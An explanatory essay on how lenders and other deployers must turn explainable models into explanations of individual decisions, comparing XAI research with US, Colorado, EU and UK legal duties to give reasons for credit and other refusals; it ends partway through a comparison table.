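# Explainable models and the explanations owed for regulated decisions

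## An explainable model and an explained decision

A machine-learning model is explainable if someone with access to it and enough skill could find out how it produces its outputs. An explanation is a statement, made for a particular recipient, of why one output or decision came about. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have worked mainly on explainability and have developed many methods for examining models, but laws mostly require explanations. For example, a US lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice, a letter that gives the principal reasons for the refusal or offers to provide them.

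Suppose a lender refuses a woman a car loan. It scores applications with a logistic regression on twenty factors, a formula that multiplies each factor by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability of default. It refuses anyone whose probability exceeds a cut-off. The lender's analysts can read all twenty weights and apply them to the woman's figures to reproduce her score exactly.

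Even with an open scoring formula, the lender still has to write a letter explaining the decision. The formula's twenty products and their total would tell the applicant little. The lender has to choose the few factors to include and put field names such as "revolving utilisation" into plain words. The choice of factors depends on whom the applicant is compared with, since her income may be low among applicants who just passed but ordinary among everyone who applied. If an employee overrode the score, even an open formula won't explain the decision.

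### The property and the product

Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, trace much of the trouble to a belief that explainability is enough. They argue that making a model explainable produces information that someone could use, while explaining means selecting from that information and arranging it for a person with a purpose. Explainable software is necessary for this but not sufficient, because a large enough explainable program can be very hard to explain even to an expert, and the best explanation may differ from one expert to the next. They compare the situation to surveillance cameras outside a bank, which supply hundreds of hours of excellent video. A detective wants the three seconds in which a suspect walked past, and which three seconds those are depends on whether the detective is looking for the robber, an accomplice or a witness.

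They conclude that no fixed text can serve every user, and they propose interactive systems that let people explore the material themselves. The conclusion is probably too strong for a refusal letter, which someone still has to write but whose purpose the law partly settles before anyone applies.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, make a similar separation in formal terms. They define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and some purpose. A model is explainable if there exists an explanation that is accurate, understandable to the audience and fit for the purpose. This definition doesn't require anyone to have written the explanation yet, and they say explicitly that a model may be explainable but not yet explained.

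Explaining even a small model in full takes a lot of work. PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use, has only 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. To explain it, Merry and colleagues wrote 12 statements about single predictors, each with its evidence (for example, one more year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8 per cent, which follows from the coefficient). They added 4 statements about how groups of predictors combine, and one about how the groups make up the final risk. They drafted all this with generative AI and checked it by hand against the original publications. The result meets a demanding standard for explaining a model, but it doesn't explain individual decisions. They wrote it for academics with experience of predictive models. A patient who wants to know why her own risk came out high would need a different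 explanation, and they accept that whoever builds the model must then verify that the new explanation is good for that use.

The field's vocabulary tends to blur the distinction between an explainable model and an explained decision. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, call a system explainable when it comes with an automatically generated output in the form of an explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, reserve "explainable AI" for a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that "interpretable" also has many meanings, and therefore argued that anyone who applies the word to a model should define it first.

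Lipton's own sorting is still useful. One family of meanings concerns transparency, or how the model works, and it has three levels:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, as when they can prove that fitting a linear model will arrive at a single solution.

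The other family is post-hoc interpretability, which provides useful information about an output, such as a list of similar past cases, without necessarily revealing how the model works.

The car lender's regression does well on all three levels of transparency, but none of the three involves a recipient or a decision. No type of model guarantees them, either. Lipton denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a long enough rule list is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. An analyst who cites a weight as a reason in a letter may therefore be giving a reason that depends on which other inputs the model happened to include.

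### Kinds of model and explanation

A few terms recur throughout the subject.

- An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a five-line scorecard for rearrest after release from prison, in which being 18 to 24 adds a point, being 40 or over takes one away, and a total of 1 means a risk of 50 per cent.
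- A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody computes after the fact by probing or approximating a model. A lender might fit a straight line to a neural network's behaviour close to one applicant and report the slopes.
- An attribution is a list of numbers that divides an output, or a difference between two outputs, among the input factors: of the 40 points between this applicant and a typical approved one, 25 come from credit history, 10 from income and 5 from existing debt.
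- A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. In the example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan on £45,000.

These overlap, since an analyst can compute an attribution or a counterfactual for a scorecard as easily as for a neural network. Merry and colleagues would not count an attribution as an explanation, because a column of numbers is not a claim about what the model does with the factors. They treat it as evidence that could support such a claim. That seems right for the loan letter, where someone may use the numbers to write a reason.

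### Five steps to a letter

To explain a decision made with an explainable model, a lender has to decide which question to answer and for whom, choose a reference point for comparison, select and word the reasons, check them against the model, and test them on the recipient.

The applicant, a regulator and the lender's own engineers need different documents about the same refusal. The applicant alone may have several questions. If she wants to know what counted against her, the answer is a principal reason such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". If she wants to know what would have got her the loan, the answer is a counterfactual, such as that she would have got it with $5,000 more in income. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) give both examples in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* and warn that the two kinds of answer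 can differ. A search for the easiest change will leave out a factor that she cannot change, even if the decision largely depended on it. If she wants to know whether the lender was entitled to refuse her, she needs a justification, which is different from an account of what caused the refusal.

A lender explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with a reference, which can be another applicant, an average or a profile. The official commentary on the US credit rules suggests using either the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score or the average among all applicants. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the approval line, because a notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved. They study a procedure proposed by researchers at the US bank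 Wells Fargo. It permits such a reference, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor, which describes someone well above the approval line.

The lender then selects which reasons to state, usually no more than four. The Wells Fargo procedure first merges related inputs, so that several measures of credit history become one factor, and then takes the factors with the largest contributions. The wording of a reason can omit information the analyst had. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" when the problem was that the residence was too short. This does little harm if longer always scores better. But Barocas and colleagues describe a model that could learn to score two to four years in a job higher than five or more. An applicant who reads "length of employment" in her letter could not tell whether she had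 been in her job too long or not long enough.

Checking the reasons means checking their faithfulness, or how accurately they describe the model's behavior. This requires a definite claim, and a bare list of factors is not one. "Income and credit history" might mean that the refusal depended on those two factors, or that they would have been enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests built on these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The lender therefore has to decide what it is claiming in its letter before it can check whether the claim is true.

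A letter can explain a decision accurately and still be misunderstood. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying XAI methods, treats explanation as both a process and a product, and notes that recipients interpret an explanation through their own framework, so they may understand it differently from what the analyst meant. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) defines a good explanation by its fit with the recipient's mental model, or working picture of how the system operates. Establishing that fit requires testing the letter with readers, because the lender's formula can't show what they understand, what they would do next, or whether the letter gives them contestability, the practical ability to find an error in the decision and challenge it.

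The discussion so far treats the model's output as the decision, but it is often only part of it. Babic and Cohen write that "a prediction is not a decision". Somebody also chose a cut-off. A lender may apply policy rules before the model runs, and a loan officer may overrule the result. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict rearrest. The score does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine the two themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Shanklin and colleagues confine their analysis to refusals determined solely by the model and its threshold. In other cases, the five steps apply to the whole procedure. If an officer turned down the car-loan applicant because her payslip looked altered, even a perfectly faithful account of the regression would give the wrong reason for her refusal.

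### The case for models that need no approximation

Rudin advises building inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, by which Rudin means models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that mimics the first. Rudin argues that the mimic must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would equal the original and make it unnecessary. If the mimic agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a person given one explanation cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

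A mimic can reproduce a model's predictions without using the same factors. Most models of rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a mimic could reproduce the predictions well with a rule that mentions race. A defendant would then read that the model predicts his arrest because he is black, even though the model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

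Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must predict less well, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County in Florida, a three-rule list built from age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which has 130 or more factors. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1 per cent. Simple models also leave less room for clerical error. If people mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

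Babic and Cohen also prefer interpretable models but do not share the optimism about their accuracy. They argue that in medicine and some other fields, the most accurate model may be impossible to make interpretable, and that it is better to openly acknowledge the accuracy lost by choosing one that is. The computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez made a related point on a 2022 panel, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, when she said that images and sound depend on complex relations that are hard to summarize briefly. This matters less for the car lender, whose data are in named columns, the kind of data for which Rudin's evidence is strongest.

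For such a lender, Rudin's argument achieves its aim. An interpretable model removes one source of error, the gap between the original model and its approximation, but leaves the other choices open. The analyst with the twenty weights had no approximation to worry about but still had no letter. Gyevnar and colleagues remark that even the weights of a linear regression will probably mean nothing to a layperson. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who finds the complete model overwhelming and would rather have a short explanation, in which case someone must choose what to include.

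How much choice remains in explaining a decision depends on the form of the model. Rudin's rule list applies exactly one rule to each person, and that rule supplies most of the reason. Yet one rule predicts arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. For a 22-year-old with two priors, either a higher age or a shorter record would have changed the prediction, and a letter with room for only one of these facts must leave out the other. Merry and colleagues use a more extreme test case, a regression with 10,000 factors. Each weight is easy to state, but the only account of how they combine may be that all 10,000 are added together, which is correct and tells a reader almost nothing.

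### The objection that post-hoc explanations are not unique

Babic and Cohen go further than Rudin in one respect. They hold that post-hoc explanations of the approximating kind fail as explanations because they are not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact. Their main target is LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case. Write *f* for the black box and *g* for a candidate simple model. LIME picks the *g* that minimises

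L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where L measures how badly *g* matches *f* within a neighbourhood π of the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Someone has to choose the measure of mismatch, the neighbourhood, the penalty and the class of models that counts as simple. Mathematics does not dictate any of these, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same output.

They illustrate the consequences with an invented law school that admits students on two numbers, an LSAT score (the US law school entrance test) and an undergraduate grade average. On 150 synthetic applicants, a straight-line rule makes 9 mistakes and a small neural network makes 6. The school adopts the network and explains its refusals with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary. The line and the curve almost coincide near an LSAT score of 165. At 175, a grade average of about 3.0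 is enough according to the line, but the network admits only applicants with at least 3.4. A refused applicant who relies on the line may therefore raise her grades and still be refused. Another applicant, refused with a score of 170, falls on the admitted side of the same line, so the school needs a second line to explain her refusal, and that line is wrong for other applicants. If the two compare letters, they will find that neither line describes the rule the school applied.

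Babic and Cohen liken this to a judge's clerk who has to tell a prisoner why he was denied parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner he was denied because he lacked one. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the diplomas influenced the judge. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue t-shirt, that pattern would have fitted the decisions just as well.

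The objection combines two claims. The first is that a single output may have several explanations. This is true, but it is also true of transparent models, as the 22-year-old under Rudin's rule list shows. Several counterfactuals can hold of the same refusal without any of them being false, and two people who go down different branches of a decision tree should get different reasons. The second claim, which is the damaging one, is that a given explanation may be wrong about the model in the very region where the recipient will rely on it. The applicant with 175 on the LSAT wants to know what to change, but the line is reliable only close to where it touches the curve.

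Some post-hoc explanations are not open to that charge. A lender can test a counterfactual by running the altered application through the actual model to see whether it is approved. The Wells Fargo procedure also uses the model's own outputs rather than a mimic's. It switches factors from an approved profile's values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect across those orders. A different approved profile can, however, produce a different list of reasons.

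On the 2022 panel, Babic and Doshi-Velez agreed that people put too much value on mechanistic explanations. Babic observed that patients take medicines without knowing the biochemistry because they trust the regulatory process behind them. That is a fair account of why somemight trust a model in general, but it does not help the woman with the car loan find out whether the lender recorded her income incorrectly. For that she needs a reason specific to her case. Her lender is better placed to give one than the clerk was, because the clerk could not put the same prisoner before the same judge again with a diploma added. The lender can run its model on as many altered versions of her application as it likes and discard any reason that makes no difference to the score, though it must still decide which of the remaining reasons to print.

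## Finding out what the explanation must say

The model cannot tell the car lender which reasons to print. For that the lender has to read the law that obliges it to write at all, and turn the legal text into a specification its analysts can work from. Five questions do most of this job:

- Who has a right to the explanation, after what event, and from whom?
- What must it explain: the model in general, the decision, or the model's role in the decision?
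- How specific must it be?
- When must it arrive, and does the person have to ask for it?
- What may the decision-maker withhold?

The second question matters most to the analysts because it determines what they have to compute. In the United States, the woman refused a car loan has a right to the main reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, she may be able to ask the company that scored her how it used her data to arrive at the score. A complete and correct answer to one of these requests could still fail to answer the other.

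### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal statute against discrimination in lending, gives an applicant the right to a statement of specific reasons whenever a creditor takes adverse action against her (15 U.S.C. § 1691(d)). Congress added this duty in 1976, partly to make discrimination harder to hide and partly so that applicants could learn where they fell short and correct mistakes. Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out the notice requirements in 12 CFR 1002.9. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on that section, *Comment for 1002.9*.

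The right applies whether a loan officer or a neural network refuses the application. It can also apply before anyone has filled in a form. If a lender evaluates the woman's enquiry about a mortgage and tells her it would not approve one because of her bankruptcy, it has denied an application. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant. It may state its reasons in that notice or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days, in which case it has another 30 days to answer.

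Under Regulation B, the lender has to give the specific principal reasons for its decision. It cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender that refused someone because she scored 610 and the cut-off was 640 therefore has to identify the factors that produced her score.

According to the CFPB, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the factor even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile". If the lender's rules call for automatic refusal because of one fact, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that fact. It may not give an incomplete application as the reason if it had enough data to decide and refused on other grounds.

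The CFPB sets no required or maximum number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender must still include a fifth factor if it was a principal reason, so a lender that always prints four needs a way to decide when a factor stops being principal. The regulation doesn't supply a threshold, and the commentary permits various methods for selecting the reasons.

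A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so stating only "length of residence" is enough. The creditor may still tell the applicant more.

Many lenders combine a score with a human judgment. The commentary requires their reasons to come from the component that the applicant failed, so an analysis of the model is not enough by itself. If the woman failed at the scoring stage, the lender has to cite factors in the score. If she passed that stage but a loan officer refused her because her payslip looked altered, the lender has to cite what the officer reviewed. If her score fell between approval and refusal and the officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from both components, and the advice about four reasons applies to the combined total.

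The lender's systems therefore have to record which stage ended each application and what the officer looked at.

Regulation B's notice section has no exception for trade secrets, but it requires so little disclosure about the model that a lender can keep the formula, weights and cut-off secret. A lender may use any model, including one that is not inherently interpretable, provided it can establish which factors actually led to a refusal.

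#### Key factors are not principal reasons

A second federal statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires a list that looks much the same. A lender that uses a credit score from a consumer report in refusing someone must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them. The lender usually receives these factors with the score, so it could easily print them and assume it has done all that is required.

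The CFPB says that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA, because they explain the score and the ECOA requires reasons for the decision. Suppose the woman's credit score was 700, well above the lender's minimum, and the lender refused her because the repayments would have taken half her income. The key factors might be high card balances and a short credit history, which lowered her score but did not lead to the refusal.

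Telling her that the lender consulted a credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused her because the report showed missed payments, the notice has to mention them. The two lists can match when a lender decides on the credit score alone, but someone has to check.

#### What survived the withdrawal of the CFPB's circulars

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to machine learning. In Circular 2022-03 it took the position that a creditor must give specific reasons however complex its algorithm, and that failing to understand its own method is no defence. In Circular 2023-03 it took the position that a lender could not tick the nearest item on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms if that was not the real reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If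 a lender cut a credit limit because of particular spending behaviour, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Losing the first matters less, because the commentary still requires accuracy, and a lender cannot accurately describe the factors its model relied on if it cannot find out what they were. The second circular called for more detail than anything in the text, so a lender could now argue that if "length of residence" is specific enough, so is "purchasing history". That argument is weaker for the profession example, because "insufficient income" would be the wrong factor.

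In April 2026 the CFPB finalised a rule that changed parts of Regulation B, including its treatment of disparate impact (practices that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm a protected group). The rule did not change the notice duty, so the statute, the regulation and the commentary still determine what a US lender's explanation must say.

### Colorado's wider duty

Colorado has extended a duty to explain decisions well beyond credit. *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Many insurers and health-care bodies have separate arrangements. The duty falls on the deployer, the business or other organisation that uses the automated system. Employees and job applicants have the same rights as customers.

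A person has a right to an explanation after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms, if an automated output "materially influenced" the decision. The output must have been more than a trivial factor and have affected the outcome. That is hard to establish when someone else made the final decision after seeing a score. On 6 October 2026, in an interim draft of its rules, the Colorado Department of Law proposed to presume influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed an output about the individual and the decision was consistent with it.

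Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. That is a fair point about any single case. But only the deployer has the records that could show independence, and the same draft lets it rebut the presumption with evidence that the reviewer examined substantial information independently. Putting the burden on the deployer seems reasonable, even if some people receive notices about tools that made no difference to them.

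Whether a system is covered can depend on the state. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law with the California privacy regulations that take effect on the same day. California's rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a tool that ranks job applicants if a manager who understands the ranking reviews it along with other information and has authority to depart from it. Colorado's law can cover the same tool. Where California's rules do apply, people can request the system's output about them, the parameters that produced it and an account of how the business used it.

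#### From the role of the technology to the reasons

The Colorado General Assembly required deployers to send a plain-language description of the decision, and of the technology's role in it, within 30 days of making it. Deployers must also explain the person's rights and how to obtain further details, including the system's name and developer and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The statute does not list reasons for the outcome among the required contents. Read literally, it might allow an employer to write that an automated score counted for half of the hiring decision, without disclosing what lowered the score.

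The first draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published on 11 August, would close that gap by requiring a specific and accurate statement of the principal reasons. This is a substantial addition, though the legislators did instruct the attorney general to clarify the notice's contents and declared that consumers should receive meaningful and understandable information. A notice that described a score's role but not what produced the score would hardly meet that aim.

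The August draft adds to requirements borrowed from credit law. As under Regulation B, a reference to internal standards is insufficient, and the deployer must disclose any factor that led to an automatic denial. "Credit score and length of employment" is specific enough. But if a reason rests on an inference, the deployer must identify the inference and the personal data behind it. An employer that rejected someone because it inferred her socio-economic status from her job history and address would have to tell her so. If a reason rests on a risk score, the deployer must disclose the score and the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because she scored 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of property damage, and the notice gives that score along with the rental history and credit score used to calculate it.

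Under two clauses of the draft, a deployer fails to comply if it cannot explain how the system materially influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons. This is close to the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular. The clauses do not require an inherently interpretable model, but a deployer that buys an opaque one takes the risk that nobody can produce the explanation. Developers must give deployers the information that deployers reasonably need for their notices. The Colorado General Assembly excused deployers from passing on details about the system and its data that they never received from the developer, but not from describing the decision and the technology's role.

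Deployers may withhold trade secrets and information that other laws protect, but they must tell the consumer when they do. The scope of this exception is disputed. According to Crenshaw, the October draft requires deployers to name their data sources, down to individual brokers, courts and schools, and to produce a person's final score on request. The Chamber wants deployers to name only categories of source, and argues that a disclosed score could help someone reverse-engineer the model. That risk seems overstated for a single applicant with one score, but less so for an organised group comparing many. Naming the source is useful because a woman whose file contains another person's eviction can do little with "public records", but can write to a named court or broker.

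The extra work for the car lender is modest. The Colorado General Assembly allowed a creditor's federal notice to serve for both laws if it also meets Colorado's requirements. Under the August draft, the lender would add the instructions for obtaining details and the explanation of rights. The draft doesn't require a description of the technology's role, but the statute appears to, so a careful lender would include a sentence on it. If there is no federal notice, the full Colorado disclosure applies. The Colorado Department of Law gives the example of a bank that uses a system to send a delinquent card debt to collections, an action Regulation B does not treat as adverse.

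The rules may still change. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* listed a public hearing for 26 October, and the office must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 he must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. An applicant who receives a vague notice cannot sue under the new law, though the ECOA allows private lawsuits.

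### The European Union

#### Access to the logic of an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes explanation in a person's right of access to her data. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can ask the controller of the processing for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and for the significance and envisaged consequences of that processing. The right applies at least to decisions under Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The controller has one month to answer and can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

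Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), predicted that the GDPR would create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it had not. Only Recital 71 explicitly mentions explaining a decision already reached, and recitals are not binding. Wachter and her colleagues read Article 15 as a right to learn how a system works in general, since "envisaged consequences" suggests information about the future. Selbst and Powles answered the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their other rights, including the right under Article 22 to contest a decision, and that a general description often won't do that. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since moved the law much closer to Selbst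 and Powles's view.

The EU Court of Justice's first important judgment on these explanations, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, December 2023), concerned who must give them. A woman in Germany had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a score about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, refused to disclose the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and maintained that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, since the agency would owe her nothing because it had not decided, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

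The judgment did not specify how strongly the lender must rely on the score for the rule to apply, so the agency may fall outside it if the lender gives the score little weight beside its own enquiries. US law still differs sharply, because the lender must give the reasons for the decision even if it bought the score from somebody else, and the FCRA notice states that the reporting agency did not make the decision.

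The second judgment concerned what the answer must contain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she was insufficiently creditworthy according to an automated assessment. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gave her a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.

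The Court rejected both a complex formula and a detailed description of every computational step as explanations, because neither is concise and intelligible. The car lender could not meet this duty by sending the applicant its twenty weights. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, can omit a principal reason, so a European controller may be able to satisfy Article 15 with a document that would not satisfy Regulation B.

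A controller can no longer decide for itself whether a trade secret justifies withholding an explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal one, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also held that a member state cannot decide the matter in advance with a general rule against disclosure, as Austrian law had done. The procedure lets someone outside the company examine the protected material, but it will help the applicant only if the authority has the skill to judge whether an explanation without the secret is still adequate.

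Neither Article 15 nor the two judgments require an inherently interpretable model. The controller must still explain the procedure it actually used, even if the procedure's complexity makes that hard.

#### The newer right in consumer credit

Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, states more directly what the explanation must include. It has applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. If a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

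The word "involves" makes this right wider than the GDPR's in one respect. An applicant does not have to show that the decision was solely automated or that a loan officer relied heavily on a score. If an officer refused her after looking at an automated assessment and her payslip, she can still ask for the explanation. The explanation also comes from the lender, so she doesn't have to work out whether a credit agency counts as the decision-maker.

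The directive makes the explanation part of a right to human intervention, so a lender would have trouble complying if it generated the letter automatically and had no staff able to discuss it. The lender must tell a rejected applicant about the rejection without delay and, if the assessment was automated, about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. But Article 18 has no equivalent of "specific principal reasons", so national legislators, regulators and courts will have to work out how detailed a clear explanation must be. The article does not require an inherently interpretable model, and it has no trade-secret exception of its own.

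#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds a right to an explanation that extends beyond credit decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or selects job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

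Article 86 is the only one of the three European provisions that names both the system's role and the decision. If the car lender's score sorted applications into piles and an officer then chose whom to refuse, the article would require an explanation of both the sorting and the officer's grounds for refusal. A method that examines only the model would explain part of the sorting and none of the officer's grounds. The article sets no deadline and doesn't specify a number of reasons.

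Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In ordinary consumer credit, that right will probably come mostly from the new directive. Article 86 should matter more to a rejected job applicant whose employer used a ranking tool but made the final choice itself, since the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not cover her case.

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the better reading is that the right it grants has no practical effect until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and moved the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to that later date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The amendment did not change Article 86, but the article covers only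 high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Someone could still argue that the right already has effect because Annex III already lists the relevant systems.

Some people will wait longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. A private lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged could therefore remain outside Article 86. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their systems into compliance.

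Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers may achieve this with documentation and analytical tools, and the Act's design rules do not require an inherently interpretable model. Providers owe this duty of explainability to the deployer, who must then use what they supply to produce the explanation that the affected person is entitled to under Article 86.

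### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. They allow organisations to automate significant decisions more freely than before, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. In return, Article 22C requires organisations to have safeguards that give people information about the decisions taken and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

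These safeguards apply when a significant decision is made without meaningful human involvement. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal would probably not count as meaningful involvement. Article 22C requires information about decisions concerning the particular person, which suggests more than a general page about algorithms, but it does not list what the information must contain or require the principal reasons. Separately, the UK version of Article 15(1)(h) still gives people access to meaningful information about the logic involved, normally within a month of a request. UK courts may consider the EU judgments in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but are not bound by them, because both came after the UK left the EU.

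UK credit law fills little of the gap. Under section 157 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that decides not to proceed because of information from a credit reference agency must tell the applicant this and identify the agency. The notice helps her find an error in her file, but it is closer to the FCRA's disclosure that a lender used a report than to the reasons for refusal that the ECOA requires.

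The most detailed help comes from *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. It distinguishes process-based explanations, which describe how an organisation designed, tested and governs a system, from outcome-based explanations, which describe in everyday language how a particular result came about. It applies this distinction to six subjects: the rationale, responsibility for the system, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

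A process-based explanation of the data would describe which records the lender used to train its model and how it checked their quality. An outcome-based explanation would identify which of the car-loan applicant's own details went into her score and where the lender got them. If the lender recorded her income as £2,100 a month when she earns £3,100, only the outcome-based explanation could reveal the mistake. The process-based one might still matter to a regulator who wants to know whether such mistakes are common.

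The ICO's split is useful outside the UK because organisations often have process material ready. They wrote it for auditors, and it applies to every customer without anyone checking individual files. But process material cannot replace the reasons for a refusal under Regulation B, and after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* it is unlikely to satisfy Article 15 of the EU's GDPR unless the controller connects it to the applicant's own data and result.

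UK law does not require an inherently interpretable model. The ICO's guidance encourages organisations to consider one, particularly when the data concern people's social circumstances, and to use a less transparent model only if they have thought through the risks and can supplement it with tools that explain its results. Departing from this guidance does not in itself break the law.

### The specifications side by side

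The table lists what a decision-maker's staff would need to know before selecting reasons. It has separate entries for FCRA key factors and ECOA reasons because a lender that uses a credit score may owe both.

| Regime | Who has the right | What to explain | How specific | When | What the decision-maker may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Credit applicants and customers after adverse action, by a person or a model | The decision, using the component the applicant failed | Accurate, specific principal reasons; no duty to describe how or why a factor counted | Within 30 days of a complete application, as reasons or as notice of the right to request them | The formula and weights; no trade-secret exception for the reasons |
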